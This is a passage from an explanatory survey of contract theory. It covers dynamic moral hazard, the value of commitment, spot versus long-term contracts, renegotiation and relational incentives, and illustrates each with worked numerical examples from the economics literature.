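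Salanie and Rey (1996), in *On the Value of Commitment with Asymmetric Information*, extend their earlier theorem to cases like these. Renegotiable short-term contracts can still be as efficient as renegotiation-proof long-term contracts, but that is a weaker benchmark than full commitment. In the example, the committed employer earns 15 only because she refuses to offer 20 in February to someone who turned down 10 in January. By then both sides would gain from the higher offer, so no renegotiation-proof contract can rule it out.

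Spot contracts can fall short even of this weaker benchmark. Salanie and Rey find them much less efficient when the agent has private information, even if he does not need to smooth his consumption. They attribute the loss to the ratchet effect and to time inconsistency in the rents the principal leaves to an informed agent. They conclude that some limited commitment seems both necessary and sufficient to reach the best renegotiation-proof outcome.

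A principal with several agents can sometimes do without a long-term contract. In *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024), the principal can commit only to one-period contracts, but everyone sees when she changes the terms. If she breaks a past promise, the agents stop revealing information from then on. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this threat to let her learn about them. The threat depends on how the agents treat a principal who has broken her word, and the simple Markov benchmark excludes this kind of dependence on history.

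The agent can also create private information through his hidden effort. In *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation* (2012), neither side knows at first how difficult the job is. If the agent shirks and the result is poor, the principal concludes that the job is harder than she thought. He knows that his shirking was partly to blame, and this difference in beliefs is always profitable for him. To keep him from shirking, she has to offer stronger incentives. But stronger incentives in later periods make it more profitable to mislead her now, so the problem gets worse as the relationship gets longer.

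Even if the agent has no private information at the start of each period, he has some once he chooses his effort. The theorems assume that the two sides do not renegotiate between that choice and the result. Suppose they can, and the agent has just worked under a contract that pays 144 or 64. The employer believes he worked, so she no longer needs him to bear risk. She offers him a certain 100, which gives him the same utility and saves her 4 on average, and he accepts. But an agent who expects this offer has no reason to work. Stole uses this argument, from work by Fudenberg and Tirole and by Ma, to show that the agent cannot choose more than the minimum effort with certainty. At most he can randomise, which leaves the employer unsure whether he worked.

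Stole also presents a result from Hermalin and Katz in which renegotiation at the same moment helps. Suppose the employer sees the agent's effort but cannot prove it in court. She sells him the project at the start. After he has worked, but before the result is known, he offers to sell it back at its expected value given the effort she has seen. He gets the full benefit of his work and bears none of the risk. The employer can charge for that benefit in the original price, so she earns as much as if a court could verify his effort.

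## Can the agent's savings replace the principal's promise, and how much is lost otherwise?

In the four-month job, spot contracts did as well as full commitment if the agent could both save and borrow. If he could only save, the cost of risk was 2.5 instead of 1. Karaivanov and Martin (2018), in *Markov-Perfect Risk Sharing, Moral Hazard and Limited Commitment*, study an agent who can only save, who works forever, and whose effort is hidden in every period. They prove that his savings can fully replace the principal's promises about later pay, as long as he remains free to leave.

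The principal in their model is an insurer, and the agent works for himself. Think of a farmer who hands his harvest to the insurer each year and receives a payment that varies less than the harvest does. Many risk-neutral insurers compete for his business. They can see his savings and his output but not his effort, and nobody can commit beyond the current year. A year goes as follows:

1. The agent arrives with assets a. Insurers offer contracts that specify a payment τᵢ for each possible output yᵢ.
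2. He accepts one and chooses his effort e.
3. Output appears, the insurer pays him, and he divides his money between consumption cᵢ and next year's assets aᵢ.

Either side can leave at the start of a year but not partway through, so the agent cannot bring in a good harvest and then refuse to share it.

His assets are the payoff-relevant state. Let V(a) be the lifetime utility he expects in equilibrium if he starts the year with a. Because of competition, the insurer offers the contract he likes best among those that break even. With a gross interest rate of r, his consumption is cᵢ = ra + τᵢ − aᵢ, and the contract has to

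- maximise Σ πᵢ(e)[u(cᵢ) + βV(aᵢ)] − e,
- subject to Σ πᵢ′(e)[u(cᵢ) + βV(aᵢ)] = 1,
- u′(cᵢ) = βV′(aᵢ) for every output,
- and Σ πᵢ(e)(yᵢ − τᵢ) = 0.

The first constraint makes the chosen effort worthwhile for him, since an extra unit of effort lowers his utility by one unit. The second makes the planned savings his best choice, and the third sets the insurer's expected profit to zero. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the maximum equals V(a) at every level of assets. This year's insurer takes V as given, just as the salesman's employer took his costate function as given, so she can affect his future only through the assets he carries forward.

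### Why he saves the right amount

Karaivanov and Martin show that the agent's consumption satisfies Rogerson's condition, adjusted for interest. Earlier, an agent whose consumption satisfied this condition wanted to save more than the contract allowed, and his savings weakened his incentives. Here he is content to save the planned amount because next year's insurer will see his savings.

The agent with utility 2√c consumes 64 or 144 with equal chance, and he works only if the gap in utility between the two outcomes is at least 8. If he brings one extra unit of money into the period and the payments stay the same, the gap shrinks to 7.96 and he shirks. The insurer therefore adjusts the payments to restore the gap to 8, so that he consumes about 64.8 or 145.2. The extra unit then adds 0.100 to his expected utility instead of 0.104. If he is consuming 100 today, an extra unit today is also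 worth 0.100 to him, so he has no reason to save more.

It follows that an insurer who could dictate his savings would choose the same amount as he does.

### From assets to promised utility

The four-month job shows how savings replace a promise. After a success in January, the agent saves 30.75 and spends it over the next three months. A promise of 63 units of utility would give him the same consumption at the same cost, and the only difference is that the principal would hold the 30.75 instead of the agent.

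After a failure, the two arrangements also have the same lower limit on what the agent can expect to receive. An agent with no savings can expect 60 units from the last three months. Under spot contracts, he cannot expect less than that if he cannot borrow. A committed employer cannot give him less either if the agent is free to leave, because he would take another job.

Karaivanov and Martin prove the general result by turning the insurer's problem around.

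1. V(a) rises with a, so each level of promised utility between V(0) and the value of the largest possible assets corresponds to exactly one level of assets.
2. Suppose the insurer maximises her profit while giving the agent V(a), instead of maximising his utility while breaking even. She ends up with the same contract and a profit of zero. If she could earn more, she could pass the extra money on to him without changing his incentives, and he would get more than V(a), which is already the most he can get.
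3. Now let her take his assets at the start and owe him V(a) in return. From then on she expects to lose exactly ra, the assets with interest.
4. In the recursive problem with promised utility, replace each new promise w′ with V(aᵢ). The result is the one-year problem above.

The spot contracts therefore produce the same consumption and effort, after every history, as an infinite contract that binds only the insurer. The borrowing limit aᵢ ≥ 0 becomes the requirement that no promise falls below V(0), the value the agent would get if he left with nothing and signed with another insurer.

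An insurer who commits to a long-term contract can hold the agent's savings or let him hold them himself, so many asset paths are consistent with the same contract. With spot contracts there is only one such path, which economists can compare with data on wealth.

The equivalence depends on free entry, which keeps profits at zero every year at every level of wealth, so the insurer and the agent agree on how much the agent should save. Insurance must also be non-exclusive, so that an agent who leaves can sign with someone else immediately, and both sides must earn the same return on assets. The proof assumes that promises never exceed the value of the largest possible assets, but a long run of good harvests might push promises above that limit. Karaivanov and Martin check by computer that this does not happen in their calibration, but they have no general proof. The earlier equivalence theorems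 do not cover this case, partly because they assume a finite horizon.

### What it costs that the agent can leave

Full commitment binds the agent as well as the insurer, but savings do not bind the agent. In the four-month job, binding him would lower the cost of risk from 2.5 to 1, because the employer could then keep his pay below the going wage after a failure.

Competing insurers earn nothing with or without commitment, so the value of dynamic commitment to the principal is zero and the agent gets the whole gain. To measure that gain, Karaivanov and Martin calibrate the model to the United States, with one-year periods and no borrowing. They take the discount factor (0.924), interest rate (6.1%) and risk aversion (1.5) from earlier work by Castañeda, Díaz-Giménez and Ríos-Rull on American earnings and wealth. Output can be 0.1, 0.315 or 0.978, and in the long run about 61%, 22% and 18%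 of agents produce these amounts.

They then remove one friction at a time and ask what one-time rise in this year's consumption would be worth as much to the agent as removing that friction.

| Change | Agent with no assets | Agent with assets of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the insurer can commit | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides can commit | Over 300% | Under 15% |
| Insurers can see effort, nobody can commit | Over 200% | About 15% |

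Almost nobody in the model holds more than 5, and the median agent holds 0.25, or about 80% of his mean yearly income.

The percentages look so large because they express a lifetime's gain as a change in one year's consumption. With the same preferences and steady consumption, quadrupling consumption for one year is worth about as much as raising it permanently by 8%. Tripling it for one year is worth a permanent rise of about 7%, and raising it by 15% for one year is worth a permanent rise of about 1%.

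Commitment matters most when the agent is poor, because it substitutes for a loan. The agent's discount rate is slightly higher than the interest rate on his savings, so he would like to consume early. He can do this by running down his assets if he is wealthy, but if he has none, he needs a contract that pays him more now and less later, and that he cannot leave. When Karaivanov and Martin let agents borrow up to 1, the gain from commitment fell at every non-negative level of assets. The gain rose when they made agents more impatient, because agents saved less and reached the borrowing limit more often.

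A contract that the agent cannot leave also allows harsher punishments. With spot contracts, an insurer can barely punish an agent who is already near V(0), so her effort and consumption are low. In the calibrated model, effort rises with wealth among roughly the poorest third of agents and falls with wealth among the rest.

Observing the agent's effort helps in a different way, by letting the principal fully insure the agent against a bad harvest. Poor agents value this most too, but agents still gain from it at wealth levels well above those at which they need a loan. At very high wealth this gain also disappears, because the agent hardly works.

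The 300% figure is best read as an upper bound. With these preferences, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the committed insurer can use punishments as severe as she likes. No actual court would enforce such a contract. The model also spreads wealth too evenly. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from zero to one, is 0.45, compared with 0.80 in the American data. Since the gain depends heavily on wealth, the calibration is a better guide to how the gain differs between rich and poor than to its average size in the population.

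There may be milder ways to bind the agent. In *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow* (2026), Karaivanov lets an insurance platform withhold a fixed part of the agent's income. This eases the commitment problem, in some cases enough for full insurance, but does not help when the problem is hidden income.

### When the insurer's own commitment matters

The insurer's promise has value again if she earns a higher return on assets than her client. Karaivanov and Martin (2014), in *Dynamic Optimal Insurance and Lack of Commitment*, study an insurer with market power who earns a gross return R while the client earns only r. The model leaves out effort, so the insurer fully insures the client within each year. The client's outside option B(a) rises with his assets a, and the insurer never gives him more than B(a).

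A principal who can commit takes all the agent's savings on the first day, invests them at R and repays him through later consumption. Without commitment, he can't trust her to repay him, because once he has no assets she will offer him only B(0) the next year. She therefore has to give him extra consumption immediately for any savings he gives up, and can run his wealth down only gradually. In the numerical example, the principal's return R is 1.07 and the agent's return r is 1.06, so every 100 he keeps earns 1 less a year than it would with her.

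The loss appears in the path of his consumption. While he still has savings,

u′(c) = βR · u′(c′) · [1 − ((R − r)/R) · u′(c)/(βB′(a′))],

where c′ and a′ are next year's consumption and assets. With equal returns the bracket is 1, and the insurer's lack of commitment costs nothing. If R is higher than r, the bracket is below 1 and consumption falls faster than under full commitment, because the insurer is in a hurry to move wealth out of the account with the lower return. If the client starts with little, he uses up his savings in the first year. Nothing is then left to earn the lower return, and the insurer's commitment is again worth nothing.

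So the insurer's commitment matters only if she earns a higher return than the client and he is wealthy enough. This result assumes that the insurer has market power, but competition would not remove the problem. An insurer who took a client's savings and repaid them later would make a profit at first and losses afterwards, and without commitment she would drop him when the losses began. With free entry, the client therefore keeps all his wealth in the low-return account until he has spent it.

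Market power changes who should control the savings. A client who expects next year's insurer to leave him no better off than his outside option has a reason to keep assets that improve that option. In the numerical example, he keeps savings permanently if he controls them, but an insurer in control would run them down to zero. *Market Power and Asset Contractibility in Dynamic Insurance Contracts* (2016) finds that when the two sides bargain, both gain considerably from writing savings into the contract. It also finds that when the insurer earns a higher return than the client, total surplus falls and both are worse off, although a fully committed insurer could use the same advantage to create surplus.

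### Which arrangement fits households and firms?

Karaivanov and Townsend (2013), in *Dynamic Financial Constraints*, test models of this kind on Thai households that run small businesses. Their data cover 531 rural households from 1999 to 2005 and 475 urban ones from 2005 to 2009. They compare six arrangements. In three, households have no insurance contract and either have no access to finance, can only save, or can save and borrow. In the other three, a financial intermediary offers the best contract it can under full information, hidden effort or limited commitment. Under limited commitment, a household can keep its output instead of sharing it, but it then permanently loses access to credit and insurance.

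For each arrangement, they compute how often each combination of consumption, income, business assets and investment should occur. They choose the parameters that make the observed data most likely, then test whether one arrangement fits significantly better than another.

| Data used | Best fit, rural | Best fit, urban |
|---|---|---|
| Business assets, investment and income | Saving only, tied with borrowing in 2004 | Saving only |
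| Consumption and income | Hidden effort and limited commitment, tied with full information in 1999 and saving only in 2004 | Hidden effort |
| All four | Saving only | Hidden effort |

Rural households smooth their consumption quite well, but their business assets hardly change from year to year. Median investment was 20 baht, or about 50 US cents. A household with good insurance and credit would adjust its business more often, so the small changes in assets move the rural result towards saving only.

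Differences between households with and without relatives in the sample hint at the role of commitment. When the test uses only consumption and income, the hidden-effort model fits best for the 391 rural households with relatives in the sample, tied with full information. For the rest, limited commitment fits best, tied with hidden effort. We would expect this pattern if relatives can hold each other to an agreement. But the second group is small, and the saving-only model still fits best in both groups once the test includes business assets and investment.

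The urban result does not by itself show that households are bound to their contracts. The hidden-effort model does not let them leave and the limited-commitment model does, but the two models also differ in what the intermediary can see. The test also cannot always distinguish the two models. When Karaivanov and Townsend generated artificial data from the hidden-effort model, their method identified it correctly if measurement errors were 10% of each variable's range, but at 20% the limited-commitment model fitted equally well. Their estimates of the error in the rural data range from 9% to 18%.

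None of this tests the principal's promise, because the intermediary is fully committed in all three contract models. The equivalence result also implies that the agent would choose the same consumption and effort whether or not a competitive insurer was committed, so data on those choices could not be used to tell the two cases apart. The insurer's commitment would be detectable only where the equivalence fails, for example in how quickly wealthy clients draw down their savings when their insurer earns a better return.

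Studies of larger businesses have found a similar mixture. Nikolov, Schmid and Steri (2021), in *The Sources of Financing Constraints*, compare three models of how firms finance themselves. Moral hazard fits private firms best, and limited commitment fits smaller public firms best. A trade-off model, in which a firm weighs the tax advantages of debt against the costs of default, fits larger public firms best.

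## Does commitment move rewards earlier or later?

Many jobs end with their first success, such as finding a buyer for a house or a candidate for a post. In these jobs, commitment can move the agent's reward earlier, whereas in the two-month job it moved the reward to the end.

### One success and a falling wage

*Dynamic Moral Hazard and Stopping* (Mason and Välimäki, 2011) studies a project that needs one success, worth v to the principal. The agent's hidden effort a is the rate at which success arrives, and it costs him c(a) at each moment. Both sides are risk-neutral and payments cannot be negative, so the principal pays a wage w on success and nothing before.

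Let W be the agent's promised utility while the project is unfinished. When he succeeds he gains w but gives up W, because the job is over. He therefore works until

c′(a) = w − W.

For a given wage today, the agent works less now if his prospects tomorrow are better. He also finds each extra unit of effort harder than the last, so he prefers to spread his effort over time, and a good wage later gives him a reason to postpone some of it.

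If he discounts at the rate r, his promised utility changes according to

dW/dt = rW − [a·c′(a) − c(a)].

The agent's utility at the start is the discounted sum of all the later values of a·c′(a) − c(a), the rent he earns from effort at each date. The sum isn't reduced for the chance that he finishes the project before that date, because if he succeeds early, his wage at that moment has to make up for the later rents he forgoes. The principal pays for the effort she plans for year ten even if the project ends in year two, but she benefits from that effort only if the project is still unfinished in year ten. The project is less likely to be unfinished at later dates, so she plans less effort for them. If the two sides are equally patient, the wage, the agent's effort and his promised utility all fall towards zero under full commitment.

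Suppose success is worth 100, effort a costs 50a² a year, and both sides discount at 10%. With spot contracts, the only payoff-relevant state is that the project is unfinished, so the Markov principal offers the same wage at every moment.

| | Wage for success | Success rate per year | Agent's expected utility | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot contracts | 40 | 0.20 | 20 | 40 |
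| Commitment to one constant wage | 23 | 0.14 | 9 | 44 |
| Full commitment, at the start | 31 | 0.22 | 10 | 47 |
| Full commitment, unfinished after 3.7 years | 22 | 0.16 | 6 | 45 |
| Full commitment, unfinished after 20 years | 7 | 0.06 | 1 | 31 |

At the start, the fully committed principal pays less than the spot principal and still gets more effort, because the agent has less to gain by waiting. Commitment raises her payoff by about 7 but lowers the agent's by more than 10, so their combined payoff falls from 60 to below 57. She can get more than half of her gain by committing to a single constant wage.

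The spot principal pays 40 because she considers a raise for the current moment only, which increases effort now and has no effect on W. But the agent knows that she will reason the same way at every later moment, which is why W is as high as 20. She ignores how his expectation of today's high pay weakened his incentives yesterday. A committed principal would also like to pay more than she promised, like the employer who wants to restore incentives after a January failure. After 20 years without success, her plan is worth 31 to her, while a fresh start would be worth 47.

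Mason and Välimäki also look at equilibria that are not Markov, and prove that the constant-wage equilibrium gives the principal less than any other. In her best equilibrium without commitment, the wage falls as it does under full commitment until her expected profit has dropped to what the constant wage would earn her, and then stays constant. In the example, her expected profit under full commitment drops to that level after about nine and a half years. An agent who responded to a broken promise by expecting the constant wage could hold her to part of the plan even without commitment, so the 7 is an upper limit on what the power to commit adds here.

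The timing of rewards also depends on whether the agent or the principal is more patient. If the agent is less patient, later rents count for less in his decision today, and the wage and his effort settle at positive levels. If he is more patient, the principal can promise to pay him long after he succeeds. The longer she delays, the less it costs her to promise him a payment of the same value to him, so she can get any level of effort for almost nothing. An early success then earns a large reward, but she pays it very late.

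### When the agent can keep the money

An entrepreneur who depends on an investor's money has a further reason to delay success, because success stops the funding. In *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001), he can either invest the money in the project or divert it to himself. Each period he offers the investor a share of the prize and she decides whether to fund him. Neither can commit beyond that period. Because he makes the offers, she only breaks even, and he bears any loss from the lack of commitment.

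Suppose the investor and the entrepreneur both know that the project is good. It costs 10 a year to fund and, while funded, succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. Success is worth 100, and both discount at 10%. The investor can see whether the entrepreneur diverts the money but cannot prove it in court.

If the principal always funded the agent, honest investment would be worth about 67 to him and diverting the money forever would be worth 10/0.10 = 100, so he would divert it. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium, she funds him 60% of the time. Diversion and honest investment are then each worth 60 to him, so he is just willing to invest honestly. The average wait for success rises from two years to more than three.

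This delay is meant to make continuing less attractive. It does not punish anyone, since he never diverts the money. If the investor could commit to slow the funding only after a diversion, she could fund him at full speed and he would stay honest. But after a diversion the project would be as good as before, so both sides would prefer to carry on as if nothing had happened. Bergemann and Hege show that requiring renegotiation-proofness leads to the same slow funding as the Markov restriction.

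Now suppose that the project may be bad, in which case it can never succeed. Every failure makes both sides more pessimistic. In the example, it would be efficient to stop funding when the probability that the project is good falls to 0.2, where the expected prize just covers the cost of the investment. Funding stops at 0.4 instead, because the expected prize has to cover both the investor's money and a reward large enough to keep the entrepreneur from taking that money.

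The path to that point depends on whether the investor can see a diversion.

| Probability that the project is good | Share of the time funded, diversion visible | Share of the time funded, diversion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 100% |
| Just above 0.4 | Almost 0 | 100% |

If the investor can see diversion, an entrepreneur who takes the money can ask for funding again with the project's prospects unchanged. Each honest failure makes those prospects worse, so the prize covers less and less of what he could gain by diverting money, and funding slows to a very low rate.

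If the entrepreneur's diversion of funds is hidden, the investor attributes every failure to the project, including those he caused by taking the money. She stops funding after enough failures, whatever he did, which limits how long he can live off the funding. But after a diversion he knows that the project is better than she thinks, and he has to earn an extra rent for giving up that advantage. Bergemann and Hege prove that the limit on his funding always outweighs the extra rent, so funding is at least as fast when the investor cannot see what he does. With a probability of 0.8, the project is worth 40 to him if diversion is hidden and only 26 if it is visible.

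Being unable to watch the agent gives the investor some of the benefit of commitment. This result requires that the investor cannot start watching later, which the model assumes without explanation. It also depends on the project being open-ended, and Bergemann and Hege note that it would reverse under a short enough deadline.

According to the abstract of the published version, Bergemann and Hege (2005), funding gets tighter over time when diversion is visible and looser when it is hidden. In the 2001 analysis, funding gets looser under hidden diversion only if success is worth more than 4c, where c is the cost of funding divided by the success rate of a good project (here 10/0.5 = 20). For less valuable projects, funding gets tighter in both cases.

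A long-term contract can relax these limits even if the parties remain free to renegotiate it, and it can move the entrepreneur's reward earlier or later. Suppose diversion is visible and success is worth 160. While the probability that the project is good is above two thirds, the prize more than covers the investor's costs and the entrepreneur's temptation to divert. The entrepreneur can move his reward later by giving the investor a larger share during that time, in return for her subsidising the project once the prize no longer covers both.

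If diversion is hidden and success is worth 100, the surplus comes at the end. Leaving it with the agent would give him more reason to wait. The long-term contract instead gives it to the investor, who compensates him by funding the project at a loss as early as renegotiation allows, so his reward moves earlier.

Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, study a similar relationship in which the principal cannot commit to future actions. The more the agent can expect to earn after a failure, the more it costs the principal to motivate him now, so she has a reason to make his future worse. In the working-paper version, they find that she may delay funding on purpose. In the efficient equilibria, the agent instead experiments as much as possible in an initial period, and play then switches to the worst available equilibrium. The work happens early, when it is most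 valuable, and the switch lowers the rent the agent could gain by holding back. As in Mason and Välimäki, some non-Markov equilibria are better for the principal than the Markov ones.

### When failure misleads the principal

An agent can gain from a failure even if he has no money to divert and the job continues after a success. In Bhaskar's *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation*, shirking can mislead the principal about how hard the job is. The agent in that model is risk-averse and either works or shirks, and the principal wants him to work in every period.

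In one of Bhaskar's examples, a job is equally likely to be good or bad. Hard work raises the chance of success from 25% to 75% in a good job, but in a bad job the chance is 25% whatever the agent does. Working hard lowers his utility by 2 units. If the job lasts one month, effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points on average, so success has to give him 8 more units of utility than failure to make the effort worthwhile.

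Suppose the job lasts two months, and the agent works in January but fails. Both sides then lower the probability that the job is good to one quarter. February's effort now raises the chance of success by only an eighth, so the principal must offer a gap of 16. An agent who shirked in January learns nothing from failing, because shirkers fail equally often whether the job is good or bad, so he still believes the job is good with probability one half. The principal sets February's pay so that an agent who shared her belief would be just willing to stay. The contract is therefore worth 2 units more than leaving to the agent who shirked.

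A shirker fails three times in four, so shirking in January raises his expected February payoff by 1.5 units. If he succeeds despite shirking, the principal becomes too optimistic for him, but he can quit and lose nothing. January's incentives must therefore offset a gain from shirking of 3.5 instead of 2, which raises the gap from 8 to 14.

With a third month, the gap needed in February after a January failure rises from 16 to 34, which raises January's gap to 26.8. Bhaskar calculates the extent of this compounding for three kinds of job.

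| Length of the job in months | Effort matters only in a good job | Effort matters only in a bad job | Effort matters equally in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 462 | 26.3 | 15.4 |

The numbers are the differences in utility between success and failure that the principal has to offer in the first month. The first column grows so fast because after repeated failures she believes that effort hardly matters, and she then has to offer very large rewards to get any. An agent who had shirked would know that those failures don't show that effort hardly matters. In equilibrium he never shirks and never earns the extra rent, so her whole loss is the cost of making a risk-averse agent bear so much risk.

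In Bhaskar's version, full commitment also binds the agent, so he cannot quit. An agent who shirks and ends up more pessimistic than the principal must then keep a contract that is worth less to him than leaving, which makes shirking less attractive.

Preventing the agent from quitting helps only if some result leaves him, after shirking, more pessimistic than the principal. When effort matters equally in both kinds of job, no result does. After a failure, he puts the probability of a good job at 0.4 and she puts it at a third; after a success, he puts it at two thirds and she puts it at 0.6. He would therefore never want to quit, even if he could. Bhaskar proves that in such cases a long-term contract does no better than short contracts that the parties can renegotiate before the agent spends his pay. Both arrangements smooth his consumption, but neither reduces the extra incentive needed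 in January.

This pessimism about commitment comes partly from assuming that the principal always wants hard work. If she planned to stop asking for effort after a failure, she could pay a flat wage in February, and the agent would gain nothing from being secretly optimistic. A spot principal does this only when she no longer finds February's effort worth its cost. A principal with full commitment could also plan to do it in cases where she would later regret it, like the employer who threatens an idle February.

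The principal might also shorten the agent's time in the job. Bhaskar points to the Tata group in India, which moves its tea plantation managers every three years, though it may have other reasons for doing so.

Learning and hidden effort do not always make a long contract inefficient. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study long-term contracts with an agent who may know more about his ability than the principal does. They find that hidden ability, hidden effort and private learning generally prevent an efficient outcome only when all three are present.

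### What decides the direction

An agent compares what follows a success with what follows a failure. His gain from succeeding today is

pay for success now + future value after success − future value after failure.

If the agent can reach a later reward only by succeeding today, making it larger strengthens today's incentive, so a committed principal moves rewards later. If he can reach it only by failing today, making it larger weakens today's incentive, so the principal moves rewards earlier. If he can reach it equally well either way, its size doesn't affect today's incentive.

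In the two-month job, the employer backloaded the reward by making February's prize depend on success in January. When a project ends at the first success, the middle term is zero because every later reward goes to an agent who has not yet succeeded, so the employer frontloads rewards.

*The Importance of Being Honest* supports this explanation with a case in which the principal values only the first success, as in Mason and Välimäki, but can still pay for later ones. The agent may be able to produce a success dishonestly. An honest success makes him more optimistic about his ability to produce others, so he values rewards for later successes more if he achieved the first one honestly. The principal therefore commits to rewarding later successes. The timing of rewards depends on whether they can continue after a success, even if the principal gains nothing from further ones.

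The same reasoning helps with an apparent conflict in the literature. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the investor frontloads the entrepreneur's share to get him to open new approaches early. The paper contrasts this with ordinary moral hazard, in which the agent chooses only how hard to work, and which it associates with backloading. But Mason and Välimäki study ordinary moral hazard, and the wage in their model falls over time.

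In Sannikov's standard model, the relationship continues after good results, so later pay can reward effort today. Mason and Välimäki note that the agent's promised utility can drift up or down in that model but only falls in theirs, which they attribute to the project ending when it succeeds. Hidden effort alone therefore does not determine whether commitment moves rewards earlier or later.

The result also holds whether the agent varies his effort continuously or only chooses between working and shirking. Suppose working costs him 10 a year and brings success at a rate of 0.5, and the project ends on a fixed date. He works if the wage is at least 20 + W. As the date approaches, W falls to zero, so the wage the principal needs to pay falls to 20.

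Learning can push the other way. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* finds that when time without success makes both sides more pessimistic, the investor becomes willing to give up more of the prize to keep the entrepreneur exploring. Bergemann and Hege's condition for hidden diversion contains both forces. If α is the probability that the project is good and V is what the entrepreneur expects from continuing, he invests honestly only if his part of the prize is at least

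(c + V)/α.

A lower α raises this amount and a lower V reduces it. In the example with a prize of 100, c is 20. If he had no future to protect, the amount would rise from 20 to 50 as α fell from 1 to 0.4. But V falls from 60 to zero over the same range, so the amount falls from 80 to 50.

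## What if the principal can commit only in part, or only through her reputation?

The Markov benchmark describes a principal with no reputation, so the value of dynamic commitment includes gains that many employers could get just by being trusted. These gains can be large. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) points out that punishments based on payoff-irrelevant history greatly expand the set of equilibrium outcomes.

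Maskin and Tirole nonetheless defend the Markov benchmark. They cite its simplicity and the principle that bygones are bygones: if two situations offer the same actions and payoffs, people should behave the same way in both, however they got there. Markov models also have fewer parameters to estimate, and researchers can test the Markov restriction against data. Finally, the players do not have to agree on which punishment each broken promise deserves.

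Bhaskar and colleagues add a strategic argument for settings where players come and go. In their example, a chain store faces a new rival each period, and each rival knows only what happened in the period before. If the rival enters the market, the store can fight or accommodate, and accommodating is better for the store in the short run. In some equilibria the store fights half the time, which leaves each rival indifferent between entering and staying out. Rivals enter more often if the store has just accommodated, which makes the store willing to fight.

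If each player now has a tiny private reason to prefer one action to another, almost nobody is exactly indifferent. The next rival will not know what happened before the current period, so the store has no reason to base its response on those earlier events. The current rival can work this out, so he has no reason to care about the previous period either. Every rival enters and the store always accommodates, which is the Markov outcome.

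Bhaskar and colleagues prove that only Markov equilibria survive such small shocks if players move one at a time and all but one have limited lives and memories. An employer who hires a different stranger each season comes close to meeting these conditions, but an employer and an employee who deal with each other for decades do not.

### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose the two-month job comes up every year, with the same employer and employee. She can write enforceable contracts for one month at a time, and she promises him the prize of 60 for two successes. If she ever breaks this promise, he expects the Markov offers from then on. She keeps it if

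gain from breaking it now ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × loss in each later year,

where δ is the weight she puts on next year relative to this one, including the chance that the job will come up again.

Suppose a success is worth 70. After a January success, the principal is due to keep 10 in February. If she offered the agent nothing instead, she would earn 35 on average, so breaking the promise gains her 25, but her profit in each later year falls from 80 to 70. She therefore keeps the promise only if δ is at least 0.71.

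The principal can make her promise easier to keep by paying part of the reward early. Suppose an enforceable January contract pays 20 for a success, and she promises a bonus of 40 for February. The employee has the same incentives as before, but the principal now gains only 5 by breaking her promise.

| Value of a success | How she pays the 60 | Largest gain from breaking the promise | Loss in each later year | Lowest δ at which she keeps it |
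|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | All in February | 25 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 20 in January, 40 in February | 5 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | All in February | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20 in January, 40 in February | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the temptation comes after a January failure, when she would like to restore the employee's incentives.

An employer who gives next year at least a third of the weight of this one can therefore earn as much as one who commits to each year's contract in advance. For her, the Markov comparison overstates what the power to commit adds by 10 or 20 a year. But if the employee will probably move away after one season, δ may be below a third, and then the Markov prediction is a good one. (An employer who could commit for all years at once would do better still, because she could make next year's rent depend on this year's results.)

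Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) studies agreements that the parties enforce themselves. Neither party can credibly promise a payment larger than the relationship's future is worth to it, which limits how strong the incentives can be. The best contract can often have the same terms in every period, and under moral hazard it uses only two levels of pay. Because the gap between them is limited, the agent receives the higher level after any result that suggests effort and the lower level after any other.

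The recursive problem with promised utility can include the same limits. Morfov (2010), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard with History-Dependent Participation Constraints*, lets both sides commit for one period only. Every promise w must be worth at least as much to the agent as his outside option, and the principal's value v(w) must be at least as high as hers. Both outside options may depend on recent results. For example, a chief executive may get better offers after a good year. Morfov first solves the problem without the principal's limit, then attaches a severe penalty to every promise that would make her leave, so that only promises both sides would keep remain.

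Patience relaxes these limits because it makes future payoffs matter more. *Dynamic Moral Hazard without Commitment* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2015) studies a principal who chooses how large a project to finance in each period and an agent who can secretly keep the returns from a success. If both are patient enough, some equilibria are so bad for them that the threat of ending up in one largely substitutes for commitment.

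The principal's freedom to change the project's size matters more. In the equilibrium she likes best, she and the agent eventually repeat the one-period game's equilibrium, with the project at full size and the agent earning only immediate pay. An economist who saw only this late stage might conclude that promises had never mattered.

### A case where history adds little

Bohren (2024), in *Persistence in a dynamic moral hazard game*, studies a firm that sells to many small customers. The firm's hidden effort affects the quality of its product now and later, and customers see a continuous but noisy record. Bohren compares Markov perfect equilibria with all public equilibria, those in which strategies depend on public information. The public equilibrium payoffs are the convex hull of the Markov payoffs, so each is a Markov payoff or a weighted average of several. If there is only one Markov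 equilibrium, there is no other public equilibrium.

History gives the firm no effective incentive beyond its interest in its own future quality, which Markov strategies already include. Customers could threaten to switch to a worse equilibrium after a bad record, but the record is so noisy over short periods that they would often punish a firm that had done nothing wrong, and the losses would outweigh the benefit of the threat. With small customers, the record also can't be used to shift future gains between the firm and its partners, as promised utility does between a principal and an agent.

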